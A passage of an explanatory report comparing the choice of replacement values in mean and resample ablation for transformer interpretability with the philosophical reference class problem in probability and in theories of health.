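# Typical activations and the reference class problem in mean and resample ablation

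## How ablation uses a typical activation

Ablation tests whether a part of a neural network matters to what the network does. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the output of one part with a different value, and measures how much the final prediction changes. The method is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. Two common forms replace the output with a "typical" value. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over many inputs, while resample ablation uses its output on another input picked at random. But a value is typical only relative to some set of inputs, and a different set can make the same part look more or less important. Philosophers of probability call a similar problem the reference class problem, in which the probability one assigns to a single case depends on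 which class of cases one puts it in. By analogy, the reference class of an ablation is the set of inputs, and of places within them, that supplies the replacement.

### What there is to replace

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. At every position the model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Layer after layer, the model's parts read from it and add their own outputs to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

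$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through it, once attention has added its share. The attention term is itself a sum over several attention heads. Heads move information between positions, so that a head working at the last word of a sentence can fetch something from the second word. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there; its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer the model turns the residual stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

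In this report, a component is any part of a model whose output a researcher can replace, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Its activation is the value it outputs on a given input at a given position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each of the 144 heads produces a separate activation at every position. Because the outputs add up in the residual stream, a researcher can replace a single activation and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

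Researchers intervene on activations instead of just reading them because an activation may carry information that no later component uses. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, but Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that they are local, and in a highly nonlinear model a tiny change can be a poor guide to what would happen if the component's contribution were removed.

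Removing a component has no obvious meaning inside a transformer. Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass* that a component's output has no null value, so an ablation must write something in its place. Later components take that replacement as input.

### The running example

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification. The model is tiny by present standards, but the task became the standard test bed for ablation methods. Take the sentence

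*When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for*

The natural next word is "Mary". A simple procedure can produce this answer by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their task prompts from 15 templates, which are sentence frames with slots for two names and, in most cases, a place and an object. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and filled every slot with a single-token word, so that prompts from the same template line up token by token.

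The counterfactual prompts use the same templates with three different names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this one:

*When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for*

The sentence is still grammatical, and a name is still a sensible continuation. But no name repeats, so nothing in the sentence indicates which name is correct.

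To score the model on a task prompt, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$\text{LD}(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{Mary}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{John}}(x).$$

Across 100,000 task prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If an ablation lowers both names' logits by the same amount, the logit difference doesn't change, even though the model has become less likely to produce either name.

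### Four kinds of replacement

In Li and Janson's notation, $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and $A(x)$ is the activation of component $A$ on that input. Then $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output when it runs on $x$ with component $A$ set to $a$ and everything downstream recomputed. The ablations differ only in the value of $a$. Let $R$ be the reference class.

| Ablation | Model run | Where the replacement comes from |
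|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M_A(x, 0)$ | nowhere; it is a vector of zeros |
| Mean | $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim R}[A(X')])$ | the average of the component's activations over $R$ |
| Resample | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ with $X' \sim R$ | one input drawn from $R$ without regard to $x$ |
| Counterfactual | $M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$ | the counterfactual prompt $\pi(x)$ paired with $x$ |

Suppose the component is a head that writes "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position of the John-and-Mary sentence. Zero ablation makes it write nothing. Mean ablation makes it write the average of its outputs across the reference class, which is the same on every run. Resample ablation makes it write its output from one other input, perhaps "Anna", and the next draw gives something else. Counterfactual ablation makes it write its output from the Gary, Nora and Naomi sentence.

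Zero ablation needs no reference class, but Wang and colleagues rejected it. They argued that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results noisy in practice. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) add in *Circuit Breaking* that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component, in which case it conveys a strong signal of its own. Researchers still use zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments, acknowledges that the value is arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with means as a check.

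Li and Janson also classify these methods by whether the replacement can carry information about the prompt $x$. Zero, mean and resample ablation, as they define them, are "total" because the replacement is statistically independent of $x$ and so gives later components no information about it. Counterfactual ablation is "partial" because $\pi(x)$ shares most of its words with $x$, so the replacement activation may still contain useful information.

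Two papers that both report a "resample ablation" may have run different experiments. Li and Janson use the term for an independent draw. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for the paired counterfactual prompt, which is counterfactual ablation in the table above. Miller and colleagues use it interchangeably with activation patching, their term for swapping in cached values from a different input. Other methods include adding random noise and optimal ablation, Li and Janson's proposal, which uses the constant that does the least damage.

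### Measuring the damage

Let $D$ be the distribution of task prompts and $M^{\setminus A}$ the model with $A$ ablated in one of these ways. Li and Janson define the ablation loss gap as

$$\Delta(M, A) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(M^{\setminus A}(X), M(X))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(M(X), M(X))\right].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far one prediction is from another. For resample ablation, the average also runs over the random draws. If $\mathcal{L}$ is zero whenever two predictions agree, the second term disappears and the gap is the average distance between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's, so a large gap indicates that the component is important.

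This definition counts any departure from the original prediction as damage, even an improvement. The other common option is to score both models against the correct answers, in which case the gap can be negative. The choice matters for indirect object identification because Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. Replacing these heads' direct contribution to the output with the one from a counterfactual prompt raised the logit difference.

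Ablation uses two sets of inputs. $D$ supplies the prompts for measuring the damage, and $R$ supplies the replacement. Li and Janson use the same set for both when they define mean and resample ablation, but the sets can differ. They list counterfactual-mean ablation as a separate method, but it is ordinary mean ablation with the counterfactual prompts as $R$.

Li and Janson justify using a typical value by distinguishing two ways a replacement can hurt the model's performance. It can delete information that later components needed, which is the effect one wants to measure. It can also "spoof" those components by inserting false information. For example, a head that now writes "Anna" instead of "Mary" both removes the correct name and promotes a wrong one, which may conflict with what other heads are writing about the same sentence. Using a typical activation is an attempt to delete the information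 with as little spoofing as possible.

How well the attempt works depends on the replacement. Li and Janson used each ablation method to rank the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small by their loss gap on indirect object identification, then compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation. It was 0.59 for zero ablation, so a researcher who relied on that method would have identified a noticeably different set of important components. These figures show disagreement between methods more than error in any one of them, because counterfactual ablation is not ground truth either.

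### Ablating a component and ablating everything else

Ablation can answer two different questions, depending on what one replaces.

To test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, researchers ablate only that component. If the behaviour degrades, the component was necessary for it, at least relative to the value that replaced its activation.

To test whether a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers keep that set and ablate everything outside it. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections among them, that a researcher claims carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for indirect object identification. They tested it by mean-ablating the other heads, and the circuit's own heads at positions where they had no role in the circuit. They left the MLP layers intact.

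A circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, but ablating all three together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before compensated. A small loss gap therefore doesn't show that a component was unused in the intact model.

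Faithfulness is the usual score for the sufficiency test: how closely the model behaves like the full model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Miller and colleagues express it as the percentage of the logit difference that survives,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{LD of the model with only the circuit intact}}{\text{LD of the full model}} \times 100.$$

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it is 87% faithful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) normalise this measure by subtracting a completely ablated model's score from both the circuit's score and the full model's before dividing. An empty circuit then gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. In this version, the replacement values affect both the circuit's score and the zero point of the scale.

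One can also run the sufficiency test in reverse, starting from a counterfactual prompt and restoring the circuit's activations from the task prompt. Miller and colleagues caution that this is a different test, because the restored signal can spread through connections outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit prevents this.

The sufficiency test also depends much more on the choice of replacement, because it replaces nearly the whole model. Oskin showed this on a model he trained with the GPT-2 small architecture. For individual predictions, he picked out the components that seemed to produce them and ran both tests with three kinds of replacement. Ablating the chosen components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Keeping only the chosen components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, but in 5%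 with means and 3% with resampled values. He thinks the 33% overstates the circuit's sufficiency, because most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted token, and zeros remove that opposition too. This is one small model in a preprint, but the concern is widespread enough that *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score, on the ground that the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods.

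### Which inputs, and which positions?

Zero ablation always sets an activation to zero, but the value used in mean ablation depends on the dataset averaged over, which varies a good deal between papers. Li, Davies and Nadeau average over the model's training set. Arora and colleagues average over the dataset they then use to score the circuit. Wang and colleagues average over the three-name counterfactual prompts because a mean over the task prompts would retain too much information that helps with the task. They compute a separate mean for each template.

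The mean activation also depends on which token positions we average over. Suppose we replace a head's activation at the second "John" in the running example. If we average over the same position in other prompts from that template, the replacement blends the head's outputs at names. If we average over every position of every prompt, it also includes the head's outputs at "the", "store" and the comma. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of how language models do sums, computes its means from comparable positions across prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), on attention heads in reasoning models, recommends a reference distribution "ideally matched in token position and prompt/template structure".

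The same issues apply to resample ablation, since the random draw also has to come from some set of inputs. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the kind of replacement value and the positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. Yet "mean" and "resample" are single entries on that list, so two studies could match on all six choices and still write different vectors into the same head because they drew on different inputs. The formulas for mean and resample ablation don't specify what $R$ should be.

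## The reference class problem in probability

The same problem arises when we take a probability from a table of statistics. The table gives the proportion of people in a group who experience an event, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which group to use for a particular person. Philosophers have argued about how to choose the group since the nineteenth century.

### John Smith and his classes

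John Venn (1876), in *The Logic of Chance*, imagines a fifty-year-old man called John Smith. If eight out of ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, Smith's chance of reaching sixty-one seems to be 80%. This estimate assumes that men aged fifty are the right group for him. Usually an insurer starts with Smith and has to find a group for him. He has indefinitely many attributes, each of which puts him in a different class.

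Venn varies the details to show how widely the answers can differ. Suppose Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Of men aged thirty, 98 in 100 live another year. Venn supposes the figure is 90 in 100 for residents of India and 20 in 100 for people with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, and all three figures can be true. Universal statements don't cause this problem. If no man with this cancer lives five years, then Smith won't either, and no other true universal statement can imply that he will.

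Venn distinguishes a mild form of the problem from an aggravated one. In the mild form, the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within humans and humans within animals. Smith is an animal, and perhaps 99 in 100 animals die within a year, but nobody would insure him on that basis because most animals resemble him so little. Members of a narrower class resemble him more, but there are fewer of them, and a class defined by enough attributes has no statistics at all. Venn advises widening the class only until the extra cases stop making up for the loss of resemblance. He regards this as a concession to the shortage of data, because the narrower class would be better if it had enough people in it.

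In the aggravated form, the classes overlap and neither contains the other. Smith is now an Englishman with tuberculosis (a "consumptive") who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living there, while nine out of ten consumptives benefit. These two figures don't determine whether Smith is likely to benefit. Suppose 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives have moved to Madeira, and 50 people belong to both groups. All 50 could have been harmed, or all 50 could have benefited, and both figures would still be correct.

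Most people would probably go by Smith's lungs, because they matter more to his health than his birthplace does. Venn agrees that this is sensible but points out that it relies on medical knowledge that neither table contains.

An insurance office could use either table and still be right on average in the long run, provided that the proportions of its customers stayed the same. This would fail once consumptive Englishmen learned that they got better terms by registering as consumptives, because the mix of customers insured under each table would change. Venn proposes collecting separate figures for consumptive Englishmen. Until someone does, a table can be accurate for the customers as a whole but a poor guide to Smith.

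### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, discussed the reference class problem under its present name in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He also gave the classic rule for dealing with it, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. Thorn notes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that Venn's work already contained the main elements of this rule.

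Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a group to a probability for one member. Thorn's example is a neighbour's dog, Flint. Let $\text{freq}(T \mid R)$ be the share of class $R$ that has property $T$. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and Flint is a dog, then one has a reason to put the probability that Flint has fleas at 0.05. The reason is defeasible, meaning that further information can override it. Formally, a direct inference from $R$ fails if there is a known class $R'$ such that

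$$\text{Flint} \in R', \qquad R' \subset R, \qquad \text{freq}(T \mid R') \neq \text{freq}(T \mid R).$$

Flint is a dachshund, so a reliable figure for dachshunds replaces the figure for dogs.

The philosopher Alan Hájek objected in 2007 that this rule often fails to pick out a class. "Reliable" is vague, so one statistician may accept figures from 200 dachshunds while another wants 2,000, and they may use different classes as a result. Two classes can also be equally narrow, and many pairs can't be compared for narrowness because neither is a subset of the other.

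Thorn illustrates this last case with Flint's lifespan. Suppose that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years, and that nobody has figures for dachshunds, which are both. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in this case. Thorn finds this too strict and suggests that a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable. That may be sensible to believe, but the actual figure for dachshunds could still lie well outside the interval, as in the Madeira case.

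Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the philosopher Bolinger's version of a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert say the data can't resolve this conflict, since there are no statistics for a class with one member.

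The counts show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. None of the three classes gives this answer, because each uses only one of the counts. If eleven people had paid, the counts would have left the question open and the conflict would have been real. The example suggests that looking for the single best class can waste evidence, even when the search can't be avoided.

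A rule that prefers narrow classes also needs some limit on what counts as a class. The narrowest class containing Flint is the one that contains only Flint. The frequency of long life in it is either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which until Flint reaches twelve or dies. Henry Kyburg proposed stating frequencies as intervals. A narrower class then overrides a broader one only if its interval doesn't contain the broader class's interval. For example, if 25% of Californians have a degree, and the figure for southern Californians is known only to lie between 10% and 40%, Kyburg's rule still allows using 25% for a southern Californian. The class containing only Flint has the interval from 0 to 1, so it never overrides anything. Thorn accepts the general approach but argues that Kyburg's condition allows some inferences that it should block.

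Kyburg also noticed that one can construct a class to produce a chosen statistic. One such class contains Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reached twelve, but this is no evidence about whether Flint will. Philosophers usually rule out such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, which support generalisation to new cases. Thorn complains that they have mostly left that notion unexplained, and he tries to replace it with criteria for when a statistic is relevant.

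### Two problems under one name

Reichenbach's rule is advice about what to believe. It doesn't determine whether Smith has a probability of reaching sixty-one that is independent of any class. Hájek therefore separates the metaphysical problem of whether an event that belongs to many classes has one true probability from the epistemological problem of which available probability should guide a person's beliefs and decisions.

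He thinks that the metaphysical problem disappears once conditional probability is treated as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind from them:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)}.$$

Hájek treats conditional probability as more basic than unconditional probability. In his view, every probability relates an event to a condition, so "the probability that Smith reaches sixty-one" is incomplete without a condition. That probability can be 0.8 given that Smith is a fifty-year-old man and much lower given that he is a fifty-year-old with tuberculosis. These probabilities don't conflict because they have different conditions.

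This doesn't help the insurer, who has to quote one premium and so must pick one probability to act on, even with a complete list of conditional probabilities. Conditioning on everything known about Smith leads back to a class with hardly anyone in it, even though it sounds like the right policy. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

Hájek remarks that the reference class problem matters little when the rival probabilities nearly agree. If men of fifty have an 80% chance of reaching sixty-one and Englishmen of fifty have a 79% chance, the choice of class barely affects Smith's premium, whereas in the Madeira example it reverses the advice.

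Many philosophers treat the problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in a class or a sequence of cases. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations (classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist). Some versions avoid the problem, but he calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should use probability as a guide in life. For example, a subjectivist who allows any degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability never has to choose a reference class. But 0.8 and 0.2 are then equally acceptable values for Smith, and the theory gives the insurer no reason to prefer either.

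The same argument has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret a probability for an individual patient as a credence, or degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations to use. A doctor who calls a 30% risk her own credence still needs a reason for choosing 30% rather than 60%, and the obvious reason is a frequency among similar patients.

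Thorn is less pessimistic. He holds that Hájek's doubts about direct inference depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version, and that writers who call the problem fatal usually do little more than describe it. His criticism has some force where classes are nested or constructed for the purpose, because he offers his own proposals for those cases. He comments only briefly on overlapping classes with no narrowest member, the case that troubled Venn most.

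### Classes that cannot be usefully divided

Wesley Salmon approached the choice differently. He required a reference class to be homogeneous, which means that no further relevant subdivision exists. In symbols, $R$ is homogeneous for an outcome $T$ if

$$P(T \mid R \cap C) = P(T \mid R)$$

for every property $C$ that one could use to select a part of $R$. The property can't be the outcome itself, or no class with mixed outcomes would ever qualify. Men aged fifty are not homogeneous for survival to sixty-one, because selecting the consumptives changes the rate. If selecting the red-haired men leaves the rate as it was, hair colour gives no reason to divide the class.

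Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class to which the individual belongs. This removes Venn's trade-off between resemblance and numbers, because closer resemblance within a homogeneous class makes no difference to the outcome, and a broad class supplies plenty of cases. It also explains what is wrong with the class of all animals, which mixes groups with very different death rates.

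However, nobody can confirm that a class is homogeneous, because the condition covers every possible way of dividing the class and, as Roth and Tolbert point out, finite data can't test them all. A statistician can show that a class is not homogeneous by finding one property that changes the rate, but even after a hundred properties have made no difference, another might change it.

### Many predictions at once

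Roth and Tolbert consider predictions made for thousands of people instead of one. For example, a hospital might use a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of readmission. Every estimate faces Smith's problem, but Roth and Tolbert argue that the arbitrariness need not accumulate until two equally well-supported models disagree about a large share of the patients.

Let $f(e)$ be the model's prediction for patient $e$, and let $F(e)$ be 1 if the patient returns and 0 otherwise. The model is consistent with a reference class $S$, up to an error $\epsilon$, if its average prediction for that class is close to the actual rate:

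$$\left| \mathbb{E}[f(e) \mid e \in S] - \mathbb{E}[F(e) \mid e \in S] \right| \leq \epsilon.$$

A model can meet this condition for many overlapping classes at once, a property called multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 how to produce such models from a finite amount of data. The hospital therefore doesn't have to choose between grouping patients by age and grouping them by diagnosis. But two models may meet the condition for every class on the list and still give different predictions for the same patient.

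The solution uses the disagreement to define a new class. Suppose the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of patients. These patients fall into two groups, those for whom model A predicts the higher risk and those for whom model B does. At least one group contains a fraction $\epsilon/2$ or more of all patients. Within that group, the models' average predictions are more than $\epsilon$ apart, so they can't both be within $\epsilon/2$ of the group's true readmission rate. If A averages 30% and B averages 50%, at least one of them is off by ten percentage points or more, whatever the true rate is.

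The hospital then looks up how many of these patients returned and corrects whichever model was wrong. Each correction lowers that model's mean squared error by an amount on the order of $\epsilon^3$. The error can't fall below zero, so the process ends after a number of rounds on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$. The theorem, from earlier work by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, is that with high probability the final models differ by more than $\epsilon$ on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of patients, and neither is less accurate than when it started.

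For example, Roth and Tolbert consider two fairly accurate models that must agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Their bounds, which leave out constant factors, are 800 rounds and about 34,000 data points. The amount of data doesn't grow with the number of facts recorded about each patient.

The theorem shows that someone with two models that disagree can always improve at least one of them instead of choosing between them arbitrarily. It doesn't imply that models trained in the ordinary way will agree, and Roth and Tolbert note that in practice they often don't.

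The reference class problem remains for a single patient, as they say. Alice may be among the 5% on whom the final models still disagree, possibly by a wide margin. Even if the models agree about her, the data have confirmed only their averages over groups, and those averages can be right while the figure for her is wrong. The procedure also depends on observable outcomes, such as whether a patient returns to hospital. The choice of a replacement activation has no equally obvious outcome to check against.

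### What is typical, and of which group?

Choosing a reference class causes the same difficulty for claims about what is typical as it does for claims about probability. The clearest example comes from the philosophy of medicine.

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, argues that health is a matter of biological fact and involves no value judgement. He defines a normal function of an organ as its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction among members of the reference class. An individual is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that reduces some ability below that level. The reference class is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", which he specifies as members of a species of the same sex and age group.

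Boorse needs a reference class because statements about function describe populations. The lens of the human eye focuses light on the retina, even though some people have cataracts. If a squirrel once escaped a passing car because its tail was caught in a crack, protection from cars would still not be a function of squirrels' tails. A physiology textbook describes a composite, such as "the frog", averaged over many specimens, and Boorse accepts that no actual frog may match it in every respect.

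He makes the class smaller than the species because the sexes and age groups differ in how their bodies work. Something is wrong with an adult who can't walk, but not with a baby who can't. Some variation can stay within a single class. For example, human blood is typically type A, B, AB or O. He thinks sex differences can't be handled by listing alternatives this way, because each sex has a whole set of characteristics that occur together.

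In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) accepts that Boorse needs reference classes and asks what justifies his choice of them. If unusually heavy drinkers were a reference class, a liver that worked about as well as is typical for them would be healthy by Boorse's definition. To avoid this result, Boorse has to allow classes based on age and sex while excluding classes based on drinking, blindness or pneumonia. The natural justification, that age and sex are normal variation and the others involve disease, is circular because Boorse uses the classes to define disease.

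Kingma then examines the three words in Boorse's description that might justify it. "Natural" doesn't exclude enough, since diseases also occur in nature. Frequency doesn't help, because short-sightedness is common, while queen bees are rare and surely deserve their own class. "Uniform" fails because people with a particular genetic syndrome can resemble one another as closely as members of one sex do. "Design" covers Huntington's disease if it means whatever is encoded in the genes, and sickle-cell anaemia if it means what natural selection maintains, though Boorse in any case denies that evolution is relevant to physiological function.

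Kingma's test case is homosexuality. Boorse's theory classifies it as a disease because it interferes with reproductive function that is typical of men in general, although he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. Kingma imagines an otherwise identical theory that also divides people into reference classes by sexual orientation. Under that theory, homosexuality is typical of its reference class and therefore healthy. The biological facts are the same under both theories, so whether homosexuality is a disease depends on which set of reference classes is right, and she finds no empirical fact that settles this.

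Kingma anticipates the reply that Boorse's classes are the ones the concept of health involves, and that other classes would define some other concept. Boorse had said in another context that choosing to build a house from wood instead of concrete is a value judgement, but that this doesn't make "wood" an evaluative term. Kingma accepts the point but argues that it leaves him with the more modest claim that whether a person is healthy is a factual matter once someone has fixed the classes. The choice of classes still needs a separate justification. Defenders of theories like Boorse's have since disputed the charges of circularity and of dependence on values in the choice of classes.

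## What a reference class keeps and what it removes

Wang and colleagues state that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference class and preserves information that is constant across it. If a head outputs a name on every prompt in the class, its average output still indicates that a name comes next, but not which name.

This is why they averaged over the three-name prompts. Every task prompt repeats a name, so an average over the task prompts would have kept the output of a head that detects repetition. Miller and colleagues extend the principle to resample ablation, because each prompt in the class has the features that all of them share.

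*Thinking Sparks!* expresses the idea as a sum. Let $a(x)$ be the vector that a head writes at some position on input $x$. Then

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average over the reference class and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on this input. Mean ablation removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$, while zero ablation removes both.

The same paper describes a pilot experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Mean-ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 60 to about 50, and mean-ablating five comparison heads lowered it about as much. The paper attributes the similar drops to the reference class, because mathematics prompts vary so much in length, meaning and stage of reasoning, and it uses zero ablation instead. But the sum above is a reason for some caution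 about that switch. If zero ablation separates two groups of heads that mean ablation can't, the groups may differ mainly in $\mu$, which contains nothing about the particular problem the model is solving.

### Splitting the variance

Researchers can also divide the inputs into groups, for example by template, and use a separate mean for each group. Let $g(x)$ be the group that input $x$ belongs to. The replacement for $A(x)$ is then the mean of its group, $\mathbb{E}[A \mid g(x)]$. To see what this removes, suppose that the activation is a single number and write its distance from the overall mean in two steps:

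$$A - \mathbb{E}[A] = \big(A - \mathbb{E}[A \mid g]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[A]\big).$$

The first bracket is the distance from the activation to its group's mean, and the second is the distance from the group's mean to the overall mean. Now square both sides and average over all inputs. The cross term disappears, because within any group the first bracket averages to zero while the second doesn't change. What remains is the law of total variance:

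$$\text{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(A \mid g)]}_{\text{within groups: removed}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[A \mid g])}_{\text{between groups: kept}}.$$

For activations that are vectors, the same equation holds for each coordinate, and one can add the coordinates up.

In an invented example, a neuron's activations are 2 and 4 on two prompts from one template, and 7 and 9 on two prompts from another. The overall mean is 5.5 and the variance is 7.25. Replacing each activation with its template's mean gives 3, 3, 8 and 8. This removes the variance of 1 within templates and keeps the variance of 6.25 between them, so later components can still distinguish the templates.

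Suppose the lower activation in each template comes from the prompt that names the recipient first. Grouping by name order then puts 2 with 7 and 4 with 9, for group means of 4.5 and 6.5. This removes 6.25 of the variance and keeps 1. Grouping by template keeps most of the variance, even though it also makes two groups of two.

### From one group to one group per input

At one extreme, all inputs belong to a single group. The replacement is then the same on every input, the between-group term is zero, and the ablation removes all information about the input from the component's output. At the other extreme, every input has its own group. Each group's mean is then its one member's activation, so the ablation changes nothing and every component has a loss gap of zero.

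Venn wanted the narrowest class with enough members, so more data would have allowed him to narrow it further. In ablation, the narrowest class wouldn't be the best even with unlimited data, because it would replace each activation with itself and the test couldn't detect anything. Salmon's homogeneous class has the same drawback. An activation is a fixed function of the input, so if no property of the inputs in a class affects the activation, it is the same for all of them, and replacing it with the mean has no effect.

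Li and Janson's distinction between total and partial ablation describes the same range. A single mean gives a total ablation because it is the same for every input, while a group mean gives a partial one because it depends on $g(x)$, though on nothing else about $x$. Wang and colleagues' template means are therefore a partial ablation across the whole dataset and a total one within any single template. They averaged within templates because a position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another, so a mean across templates would blur the grammatical information they wanted to preserve.

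Counterfactual ablation is close to the other extreme, because each prompt has its own partner. A group can also shrink to one member by accident. Li and Janson averaged activations over 20,000 task prompts, with a separate mean for each token position. Because the prompts differ in length, fewer of them contribute at later positions. Li and Janson noticed that the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would be that prompt's own activation, which would carry identifying information. They therefore pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards into one mean.

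A replacement that depends on the input can also lower a model's score. Miller and colleagues tested how Pythia-2.8B, a language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model with means, it gave the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they instead used activations from counterfactual prompts, which named a player of a different sport, it was never right, because the replacement always came from a prompt with a different answer. If they had chosen the players independently of the original prompt, and the three sports were equally common, the replacement would have matched the right answer a third of the time. The score of 0% shows that the replacement contained information about which sport was not the correct answer.

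### When the mean comes from other inputs

So far the replacement has come from the inputs on which researchers measure the damage. Often it comes from elsewhere. Let $\mu_D$ be a component's mean activation on the task prompts $D$ and $\mu_R$ its mean on a different reference class $R$. The change to each activation again has two parts:

$$A - \mu_R = (A - \mu_D) + (\mu_D - \mu_R).$$

The first part averages to zero over the task prompts and the second is a constant, so the cross term disappears as before:

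$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(A - \mu_R)^2\big] = \text{Var}_D(A) + (\mu_D - \mu_R)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $R$, because any constant replacement removes all of the component's variation across the task prompts. The reference class affects only the second term, the shift. A signal present in every task prompt, such as the repeated name, contributes nothing to the first term, so an ablation can remove it only through the shift. Averaging over the three-name prompts removes the repeated-name signal because a repetition-detecting head has a different mean on those prompts.

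Zero ablation fits the same formula with $\mu_R$ set to zero, so its shift is $\mu_D^2$. Resampling from $R$ has the same shift as ablating to the mean of $R$, plus a term $\text{Var}_R(A)$ for the spread of the draws. If researchers use a separate mean for each group, they apply the formula within each group and average the results.

The shift is zero when $R$ has the same mean as the task prompts. Li and Janson point out that the mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared distance from the activations it replaces, so of all constant replacements, the task mean changes the activations least by this measure. A small change to an activation can still do more harm than a large one. For example, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in image-recognition networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their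 training-set means. Later layers don't respond in proportion to squared distance, and an average can be a value that a unit rarely takes. The formula therefore measures how much an ablation disturbs a component, but a researcher has to run the model to find out how much the disturbance matters.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) determined where common replacement values fall when a component distinguishes two kinds of input. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict.

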